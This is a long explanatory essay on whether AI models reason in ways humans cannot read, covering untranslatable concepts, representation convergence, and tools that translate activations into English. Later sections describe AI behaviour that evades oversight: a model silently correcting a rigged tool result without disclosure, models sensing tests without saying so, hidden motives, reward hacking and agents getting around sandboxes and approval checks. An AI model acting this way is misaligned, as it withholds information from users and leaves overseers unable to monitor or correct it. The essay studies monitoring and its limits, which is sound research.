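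The other answer concerns precedent. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. That objection would apply even if Astra's own reasoning were perfectly readable, but it depends on the prediction that deeper loops will improve performance. Nanbeige 4.2's results suggest that they may not, though that model has only 3 billion weights.

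Pachocki's comparison also leaves out something important. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure doesn't show how much Astra differs from the model just before it, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, it could do far more than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that its time horizon without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. (A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.)

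Greater depth may account for part of this increase. Astra may also do more useful work in each layer, or store more results that earlier models had to compute. OpenAI says Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor because of growing ability rather than its architecture. OpenAI could test this by training the same model without the loops and comparing the two, as Geiping and colleagues did on a smaller scale with Huginn.

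## Could a model have concepts that no human language can express?

A model can reason without words and still use only ordinary concepts. If it adds 36 and 59 in its activations, for example, we can describe the sum in existing words. It would depart further from human language if it sorted the world into categories that people don't have, which it could do even if it wrote flawless English.

### Three ways to lack a concept

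People can sometimes describe a concept that their language has no word for. Before somebody coined "doomscrolling", English speakers could already describe the habit of reading bad news on a phone for hours. Other concepts need a longer explanation. You can't explain statistical significance to a ten-year-old in one sentence, but a patient teacher can explain it to most adults with enough examples. A concept could also be permanently beyond human understanding. For example, a category might depend on a thousand small details, none of which matters much by itself, with no simpler rule behind them. People could write down all the details and a computer could apply them, but nobody could hold the category in mind.

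Asking only whether language can express a concept is too weak a test, because the model's weights and the program that runs them are, in a sense, a complete description of every category the model uses. A better test is whether a person can predict how the model will apply the concept, and *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes trying this on new examples. If a concept merely lacks a name, a good description should be enough for a person to make these predictions. A harder concept would also take training, and if a concept is beyond human reach, no amount of training would be enough.

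In *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a distinction a "xeno-representation" if a model uses it and people have no adequate concept for it. They argue that there is plenty of room for such distinctions, because a network with N possible internal states has 2ᴺ ways of dividing those states into two groups. Even ten on-off units have 1,024 states, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions, a number with 309 digits. No practical set of descriptions could cover them all. But nearly all these divisions are arbitrary, as Pierucci and colleagues accept, and the same arithmetic applies to a brain. The count doesn't show whether trained models use any division that people couldn't understand.

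Despite all this room for unfamiliar concepts, researchers keep finding familiar ones such as Texas or rhyme. Pierucci and colleagues blame the search methods. A probe needs examples that a person has labelled, and even when researchers let a program find features by itself, they usually judge the features by whether they can name them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, agrees that concepts matching no human category remain underexplored. The shortage of reported alien concepts is therefore only weak evidence that models have none, though it gives no reason to believe that they have any.

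### Does an untranslatable way of thinking make sense?

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf wrote in 1940 that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages". One of his examples was a noun in Hopi, a Native American language, that covers everything that flies except birds, including insects, aeroplanes and pilots. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. These examples show that languages categorize things differently, but they don't show that speakers of one language can't understand another's categories, since a short English phrase can explain the Hopi noun.

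The philosopher W. V. Quine had almost the opposite worry, that a language may have too many good translations. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing won't settle it, since all three are present whenever one is. Quine argued that rival translations can fit everything the speaker would ever say, as long as the linguist adjusts the translations of other words to match.

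Researchers who label a feature "Texas" face a version of this problem, because the feature might instead track something that usually goes along with Texas. Unlike Quine's linguist, they can alter the feature and watch what changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California. That rules out many labels, although Quine could reply that it only adds more behaviour to explain, and that more than one label could still explain it.

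Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this, he describes arriving in a country with strange traditions and not understanding the people, even after mastering their language. Like the lion, a language model hasn't lived a human life, but it learned to talk from records of human life. If Wittgenstein is right, its fluent English could make us think we understand it better than we do.

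Donald Davidson, who also held that a thinker must be able to interpret others, gave the best-known argument against untranslatable concepts in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). It runs roughly as follows:

1. To treat a creature's noises as language, we have to suppose that it believes things and means something by what it says.
2. We can't work out what it means unless we assume that most of its beliefs are true by our own lights.
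3. Once we can match its sentences with beliefs of that kind, we have begun to translate them.
4. If translation failed completely, we would therefore have no reason to think that the creature had a language, or a scheme of concepts, at all.

Davidson also considered cases where translation only partly fails. If a speaker calls a sailing boat a yawl when we would call it a ketch, they may have misjudged where the rear mast stands, or they may use the word "yawl" differently. We choose whichever reading makes better sense of everything else the speaker says. Davidson thought there was no sharp line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs.

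AlphaZero is a good test of this argument. The Google DeepMind program learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Suppose researchers locate a state in its network and the program plays worse when they switch that state off, but nobody can say what the state represents. Pierucci and colleagues call this identifying a representation without interpreting it. The program's success gives us a reason to think that the state carries useful information, even without translating it.

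Davidson would reply that chess moves aren't speech, and that a state can be useful without being a concept, like the bent metal strip in a thermostat. He would add that we can recognise AlphaZero's success only because we share so much with it, including the board, the legal moves and the aim of winning. We have already interpreted most of what it does, so this is at most a partial failure of translation.

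Both replies are fair, but they narrow his conclusion. It now rules out evidence only for a mind that has nothing in common with ours, and no language model is like that, because all of them learn from human writing. Under his argument, a model could still share most of our concepts and have a few that we can't translate.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected to the broader conclusion of Davidson's argument. He imagined people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine. They could talk to one another but would never grasp general relativity, and they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to grasp. Davidson's argument is about what we could have reason to believe, and we might be in the same position as these people.

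### Do different learners settle on the same categories?

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) gives a simple reason to expect strange categories. Suppose "grue" describes anything that is green and that someone examines before 2030, or that is blue and that nobody examines before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two claims imply different colors for the first emerald newly examined in 2030.

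Grue looks artificial because its definition mentions a date. But suppose that "bleen" is the reverse, blue before 2030 and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our "green" as grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards, which also mentions a date. Goodman's answer was that we rely on "green" because people have already used it in a great many predictions. If habit is all that favours it, a learner with another history could reasonably sort things differently. (Grue is still no example of an inexpressible concept, since its definition takes one sentence.)

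The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, holds that the structure of the world helps determine which concepts a learner forms. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but you need only a few summary figures, such as its temperature and pressure, to predict its effect on something across the room. The other details average out over that distance. Any learner that makes predictions from a distance would benefit from using the same summaries, so Wentworth expects very different minds to arrive at roughly the categories that people use. On this view, people use the concept "green" because it helps them make predictions, and a machine should learn it for the same reason.

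Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, and for different goals, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They expect this because few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are better at finding the best ones, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to treat two things as similar when they occur together more often than chance would predict:

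similarity = ln(how often they occur together ÷ how often chance would put them together)

If gulls appear in 2% of scenes and the sea in 10%, chance would put them together in 0.2%. If they share 1.5% of scenes, their similarity is the log of the ratio, ln 7.5, or about 2. Suppose every scene has exactly one photograph and one description. The counts are then the same in the photographs and the text, so a network trained on either one learns the same similarities. But real descriptions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech".

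The test of the hypothesis on real networks used Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, a vision model lists the pictures it represents as most similar. A language model does the same for the captions, and the score is the average proportion of items the two lists share. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With lists of ten drawn from about a thousand pictures, that is an average of 1.6 shared items, compared with about 0.1 by chance, so the overlap is clearly real, but most of each list is still different.

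Models that read text converge closely enough for one model's embeddings to be translated into another's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduces vec2vec, a program that learns to do this without any examples of the same text embedded by both models. For one pair of models, the translated embedding was closest to the second model's embedding of the same text 99% of the time, and for another pair 95%. Without translation, the closest match was never the right one. However, both models in each pair had learned from human text, so they might share our categories for that reason alone.

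### How much really converges?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Some similarity scores rise when models use more activations for each item, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pictures and captions so they no longer matched, then counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

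After this correction, the correlation between the language models' ability and a standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with a measure of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly placed the same items close together, but the distances between those items still differed. The researchers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle.

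You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think this is too pessimistic about overall structure. They link all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, then count the links that two models share. Models also agree on these links, and stronger models agree more. The agreement weakens as the researchers also require the distances to match, so models agree more on which items are linked than on how far apart they are.

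Findings differ for the most recent models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the link between a language model's ability and its match with vision models does not extend to these newer models. It finds that text and image models agree on broad classes but differ in how they arrange the items within a class. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that the trend does continue if the captions are clean and informative, although text and image models still match each other much less well than two models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) likewise shows that correcting for noisy captions changes which models seem best aligned, so the dispute is at least partly about captions.

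*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) finds that language models represent frequent words more alike than rare ones, and attributes the difference to a shortage of data. If that is right, models should differ most where they have the least human writing to learn from, which is also where people are least likely to have a word for a model's concept.

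All these tests use pictures, captions and words that people made for one another, so they can show that models share human distinctions but would reveal little about a category that no caption mentions. Pierucci and colleagues also point out that even if two models converged on the same distinction, it could still mean nothing to us.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that models share structure but sees no good reason to posit a Platonic reality behind it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations, and argues that the hypothesis still needs to explain what determines a representation's content. This resembles Quine's problem about translation, because two representations can share a structure without being about the same things.

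### Patterns that people cannot see

The best-known evidence of a difference comes from image recognition, where networks can mistake a dog for a cat after changes to the photograph that are too small for a person to notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues asked whether those changes were meaningless noise or patterns that help tell cats from dogs.

They altered photographs in this way and labelled each one with the network's mistake, so a picture that still looked like a dog was now labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone. To a person, nearly every label was wrong. Yet the new network classified about 44% of unaltered photographs correctly in a test with ten classes, where guessing would get 10%. It must have learned from the invisible patterns, and those patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs. *MonoQPM* (2026) cites the study as robust evidence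 that networks use features fundamentally different from ours.

This shows that people can completely miss a useful category, but not that they couldn't understand it, since their eyesight may be the only obstacle. People can't see ultraviolet light either, but they have a word for it and instruments that detect it. The models were also image classifiers, and text leaves less room for such hidden patterns because people can see every character a language model reads.

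### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess allows a test of convergence without the influence of human writing. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, from 2022, found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. Wentworth would predict this. But AlphaZero may also have concepts that people lack, and Huh and colleagues warned that systems built for one purpose might not converge with others.

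In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. The drop in accuracy could also mean that the program discards familiar concepts once it has used them to choose a move.

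A better way to find out is to look for an unfamiliar concept and try to teach it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this in four steps:

1. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with weaker sequences it had considered, and looked for a pattern in its activations that was stronger throughout the preferred one.
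2. They tried to teach the pattern to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know it, using example positions. They kept patterns that helped this student with new positions.
3. They kept a pattern only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.
4. They turned the surviving patterns into puzzles for four top grandmasters, all of them holders of current or former world titles.

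The second step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the third removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 in every 1,000 survived. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
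|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where it tempts Black to push a pawn, then pulls it back to the square the grandmaster would have chosen. The seemingly wasted move helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the black king's position. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and still be better off, whereas White would be losing without the pawn move.

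Ordinary chess language has a name for every part of that plan. It is harder to say what this puzzle shares with the others for the same concept, and Schut and colleagues admit that the connection isn't obvious. Even so, the grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. People can apparently begin to learn a machine's concept from examples before anyone can define it. Schut and colleagues add that a truly new concept may need a new term, because any description in existing words makes it sound like something we already know.

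The study included only four grandmasters and had no human control group. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the chosen examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may have just learned to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for players who constantly search for unusual ideas. A second group that studied random AlphaZero solutions would have tested this explanation.

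The results are fair evidence that AlphaZero has concepts that people can learn only with effort. They can't show whether it also has concepts that people can't learn, because the researchers kept only patterns that a student could learn. To find such concepts, researchers would need to look among the discarded patterns, though many of those were probably just familiar or specific to one position.

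### New words for a model's concepts

People often deal with a new concept by naming it, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried the same with language models in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, until a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" produced the intended kind of reply, such as a single sentence. They then asked the model what the word meant. To check the explanation, they substituted it for the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

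Across seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words moved Gemma an average of 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. Longer descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's explanations, moved it 83% of the way, and the best single-word synonym moved it 39%. So a model can often explain a learned concept in English, but one existing word rarely conveys it.

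Some synonyms worked for no reason people could see. For the new word that meant a one-sentence answer, Gemma gave the synonym "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model with no training on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

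The name may be a little strong for "lack", since a person given the same odd request might also guess that it meant an answer with something missing. But not every unexpected word has this effect, because "record", another synonym that Gemma suggested for one-sentence answers, made no difference. The two models also share a use of "lack" that ordinary speakers don't have, which is a small, concrete example of convergence away from human language. Google made both models, so they may have picked it up from similar training.

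Most of the concepts in this study came from people and already had names. For one that didn't, the researchers taught Gemma a new word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. With the word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it was given five examples instead.

"Answers that Gemini considers more probable" is clear English, but you probably couldn't sort a pile of answers by it. Gemma had learned to act on the distinction fairly well. We don't know whether people could learn to do the same, but we might find out by giving them a few hours of practice with feedback. If they kept failing while the model succeeded, the concept would be a modest candidate for one that is beyond us, even though English can express it.

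### When the words match and the categories don't

A model could use an existing word for a category that differs from ours. Suppose a company has a model mark urgent messages, and in all the training examples the urgent ones were also abrupt. The model could learn a category based partly on tone and call it "urgent". Its labels would match the staff's for months, but then it would fail to mark a polite note about a smell of gas as urgent. The model's "urgent" would resemble "grue" in that it had matched the human category on every case anyone had checked.

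A more complicated category would be harder to spot, because the model's mistakes wouldn't follow any pattern that the staff could name. If the model wrote "I marked this because it is urgent", that would be true in its sense of "urgent" but would mislead people who use the word in the ordinary way. Someone reading its chain of thought would have no reason to investigate, as they would if it contained a strange phrase.

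Pierucci and colleagues raise the same problem for safety tests, which check for behaviors such as deception and self-preservation. These words may describe what a model does without matching the distinction that led it to act. A model could then pass every test for deception that people had thought of and still behave unexpectedly in a case that its categories group differently from ours. If two models had converged on the same unfamiliar category, using one to check the other would help less than it seems to.

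Davidson's doubt about distinguishing concepts from beliefs affects how the staff should correct the model. If the model missed the gas note because it lacked the information that gas is dangerous, supplying that information should fix this case and similar ones. If it had that information and still passed over polite warnings about fire and flooding, its category is probably different, and more facts won't help. The staff would do better to test messages that should belong to one category but not the other, such as calm reports of emergencies and furious complaints about the coffee.

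## What can be translated back, and what do people lose where it cannot?

Testing a model on calm emergencies and furious complaints works only if someone has already guessed how its categories might differ from ours. Researchers have recently tried a more direct method, training a second language model to describe the first model's activations in English. The descriptions are already useful in safety checks, but they contain many errors, and the fluent English makes the errors hard to notice.

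### From activations to English and back

Nobody has an answer key for activations, so it is hard to know whether a description is right. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get round this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activations. They use three copies of the same model:

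1. The researchers run the first copy on some text and take its activations for one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way up.
2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives these activations in place of a token and describes them in fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activations.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close, and the reconstructor learns from its errors.

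The second and third copies together make up a natural language autoencoder. Its score is

score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error from always guessing the average)

If always guessing the average activations gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Like RLVR, this score does not reward readable English. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised it for drifting. To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the exact wording carried little hidden information.

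They also tested whether the descriptions pick out something that affects what the model writes. In the couplet about the carrot, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to suit a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Claude Opus 4.6's activations. About half the time, the model dropped the rabbit and rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead.

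The descriptions also helped researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired English prompts with untranslated answers.

A harder trial used a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), even with the new tool, an AI auditor found the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools.

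### Questions instead of descriptions

An autoencoder describes whatever helps to rebuild the activations, which may not be what an investigator wants to know. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to answer specific questions. The oracle receives activations along with a question such as "Is this statement true?" Its training set of about a million examples consists of questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the point in a text where the activations were taken.

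The researchers then tested the oracle on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. On a test involving secret instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool scored 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, the researchers got better results without using activations, by starting a sentence with words like "The secret is" and letting the model finish it.

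A right answer from an oracle can also be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. Suppose the activations reveal that a film review contained the words "dull" and "overlong". The oracle can infer that the review was negative, even if the model under study had not.

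The question can also prompt a false answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording of a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### Why a fluent translation can be wrong

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests what happens when an autoencoder starts from bad descriptions. The experimenters trained one autoencoder for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in the normal way. They started another from descriptions that Claude had written to be false but related to the text. Claude then judged the claims each verbaliser made.

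| Descriptions used at the start | Final reconstruction score | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt the activations almost as well as the first, even though nearly everything in its descriptions was wrong. This is possibly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters a great deal for the reconstruction. The falsehoods may also have been systematic. If a verbaliser always writes "a letter from Paris" for texts about dogs and "a letter from Rome" for texts about cats, a reconstructor that has learned this pattern can recover the subject from a false statement. Paraphrasing wouldn't expose such a code, because a paraphrase would still mention Paris.

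Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate than either of these. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes its accuracy as 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for the people and things the text mentions, and 24% for details. Yet its reconstruction score, 0.61, is lower than either small autoencoder's, so the score is a poor guide to accuracy. In one case, a description of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to themes than to details, and more to claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens.

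These percentages all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model was thinking may be more accurate or less accurate than these, but nobody can check them this way. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may infer things that the model under study did not.

Human vocabulary may also lack an exact word for a model's category. If the category only roughly matches our word "urgent", the verbaliser will probably write "urgent" anyway, and the reconstructor may get close enough for a good score. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained. Some of that may not matter, but it could also include distinctions that the descriptions miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, it may be unable to describe a hidden trigger for bad behaviour even when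 other methods can detect it.

In December 2026, Lindsey argued in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need for monitors that inspect activations directly is becoming more urgent, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. The errors above suggest that translation has a limited role in such monitoring. Investigators can use a tool that usually gets the theme right to decide where to look, but nobody should treat its output alone as proof that a model did something wrong.

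### A proof that is checked but not understood

People can do without a translation if they have another way to check the result. Mathematics is the best case. When Lean accepts a proof, people don't have to follow the steps to know that the theorem is true. They still have to read the statement of the theorem and its definitions, because Lean can't check whether these match what mathematicians meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement takes only a few lines.

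The original proof was about 17 million lines long. A 76,000-line version appeared five days later, on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both with computer checks. At 40 lines a page, the original would fill 425,000 pages, more than any person could read. The shorter version would fill 1,900, which a determined group could read.

A shorter file isn't necessarily easier to understand, though. One Lean command can stand for hundreds of steps that the computer fills in, so shortening a file can hide the reasoning. Understanding a proof means knowing which ideas make it work, which assumptions it needs, and what would change if one were dropped.

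The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture shows why this understanding matters. Mathematicians could follow the argument, so they simplified it, and Will Sawin then made the result much stronger. Until people understand the Riemann proof that well, they can use the theorem but will find it hard to use the method or judge how much of it is new.

Models could write explanations as well as proofs, and mathematicians could test the explanations much as the chess puzzles tested AlphaZero's concepts. After studying an explanation, a mathematician would try to predict where the argument breaks if an assumption is removed, or to prove a related result without help. If mathematicians fail these tests but models can prove the related results, science may lose few theorems. Mathematicians would still lose much of what many of them value in the subject, and would depend on models to choose which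 questions to ask next.

### Text that readers have to take on trust

Most everyday uses of AI have no equivalent of Lean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a user who asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool and report the result. The right answer was 491, but testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate analysis of its activations supported this.

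The user got the right number but a misleading idea of where it came from. That does little harm with a sum. But if a company needs a record of what its payroll software calculated, a silent correction is a serious fault, and nothing in the reply would make a reader suspect that the number had been corrected.

People already rely on text that they can't follow, such as medical notes and insurance policies. They can usually take it to a second professional, who has learned the same language and is legally responsible for the advice. For a long record of an AI agent's work, the second reader is often another model. Eadicicco (2026), in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*, quotes the AI researcher Mark Riedl, who compares the task to trying to monitor a thousand people talking out loud. A model can summarise the record, but the reader then has to trust that the summary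 hasn't left out an odd phrase that mattered.

Readers are better off when they can test the result. Someone who can't follow an agent's notes on a program can still run the program, and someone planning a journey can check the train times. Advice about a contract or a child's education is harder to test because a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

### Oversight without a readable record

The loss could be greatest when people are trying to find out whether a model is doing something it shouldn't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning has been one of the best sources of evidence for this. Eadicicco reports that the research group METR examined about 1,300 chains of thought after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Chris Painter of METR fears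 that future investigators will find "numbers everywhere" instead of readable reasoning.

In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes called monitoring models' written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity. A model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence without writing, so on long tasks it has to write down some of its working, and a harmful plan with many steps should leave traces that a monitor can read. The opportunity is fragile because models may learn to manage without the text, training may change the language it is written in, or developers may pressure models to make it look good. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how monitorable their models are and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release them.

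*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this kind of monitoring as OpenAI's main bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. The company tries to base rewards only on what the reasoning achieves, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything in the reasoning itself. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to tidy it up.

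Pachocki thinks this method is becoming less dependable, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Lindsey describes a similar trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

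Pachocki still hopes to repair the method, partly by combining it with monitors that read activations. But he concludes in the essay that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he calls for slowdowns and international coordination. He also argues that the world needs stronger models to defend against dangerous ones, and OpenAI continues to build stronger models. His warning is more credible because it concerns a weakness in OpenAI's own preferred safeguard.

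Readable reasoning can still leave things out. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the autoencoder's descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that the model suspected a test, although the model never wrote this down. The figure for real conversations was below 1%. These percentages are useful only for comparing situations, because the tool can both falsely detect suspicion and miss it. In a blackmail test, it detected less suspicion than the model had openly expressed.

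### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is to reward models for reasoning that people can read. DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language only slightly reduced its model's coding performance. The larger risk is that rewarding readable reasoning trains models to conceal things. A model that loses points whenever its reasoning mentions skipping a safety check may learn to stop skipping the check or only to stop mentioning it. A reward for writing in English puts less pressure on a model to leave out such steps than a reward for reasoning that sounds harmless, so developers should probably use only the first kind.

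Translation doesn't change the model's reasoning, but it takes a lot of computing. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so translating a 10,000-token record produces about 5 million tokens of description, which a person or program then has to read. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, required a day and a half on 16 powerful chips for the reinforcement learning alone.

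Probes take much less compute than translations because they don't generate text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect cheating from a model's activations in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A developer could run probes all the time and translate only the activations they flag, but that would still miss problems nobody had thought to train a probe for.

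Another option is to limit latent reasoning. Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, reports that Microsoft's draft code of conduct forbids its models to reason or communicate in neuralese. That could make the models much slower. Scribner cites an experiment from July 2026 in which agents that communicated without words worked four times faster than agents using text and were up to 14.6% more accurate. A company that accepts the limit may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the limit would work best if all companies adopted it.

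Such a rule also needs a workable definition. All models compute in activations between tokens, and developers could get around a ban on loops alone by adding layers. A better rule would limit how much a model can compute before it has to write something, or require a minimum score on tests of monitorability.

Mickens (2026), writing about linguistic illegibility, discusses safeguards that don't depend on reading the model's reasoning. These can include running an agent on an isolated computer, giving it only the permissions it needs, and requiring a person's approval before it moves money or deletes files. They work the same way whether the agent reasons in English, shorthand or activations. But they make agents slower and less useful, and a person asked to approve hundreds of actions a day will soon stop looking closely. The safeguards also have to withstand an agent's attempts to get around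 them. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, so isolation alone is a weaker safeguard than it used to be.

### Is the alarm overstated?

According to Scribner's article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that agents are already talking to one another in their own language but didn't identify the agents or say how common this is. Researchers have shown such communication in experiments. The phrases in Emergence World and the messages on the OpenAI agents' board were mostly English words, and a patient reader could learn what they meant.

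Networks may even be easier to read than researchers feared. Many came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence was misread. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, believes researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights.

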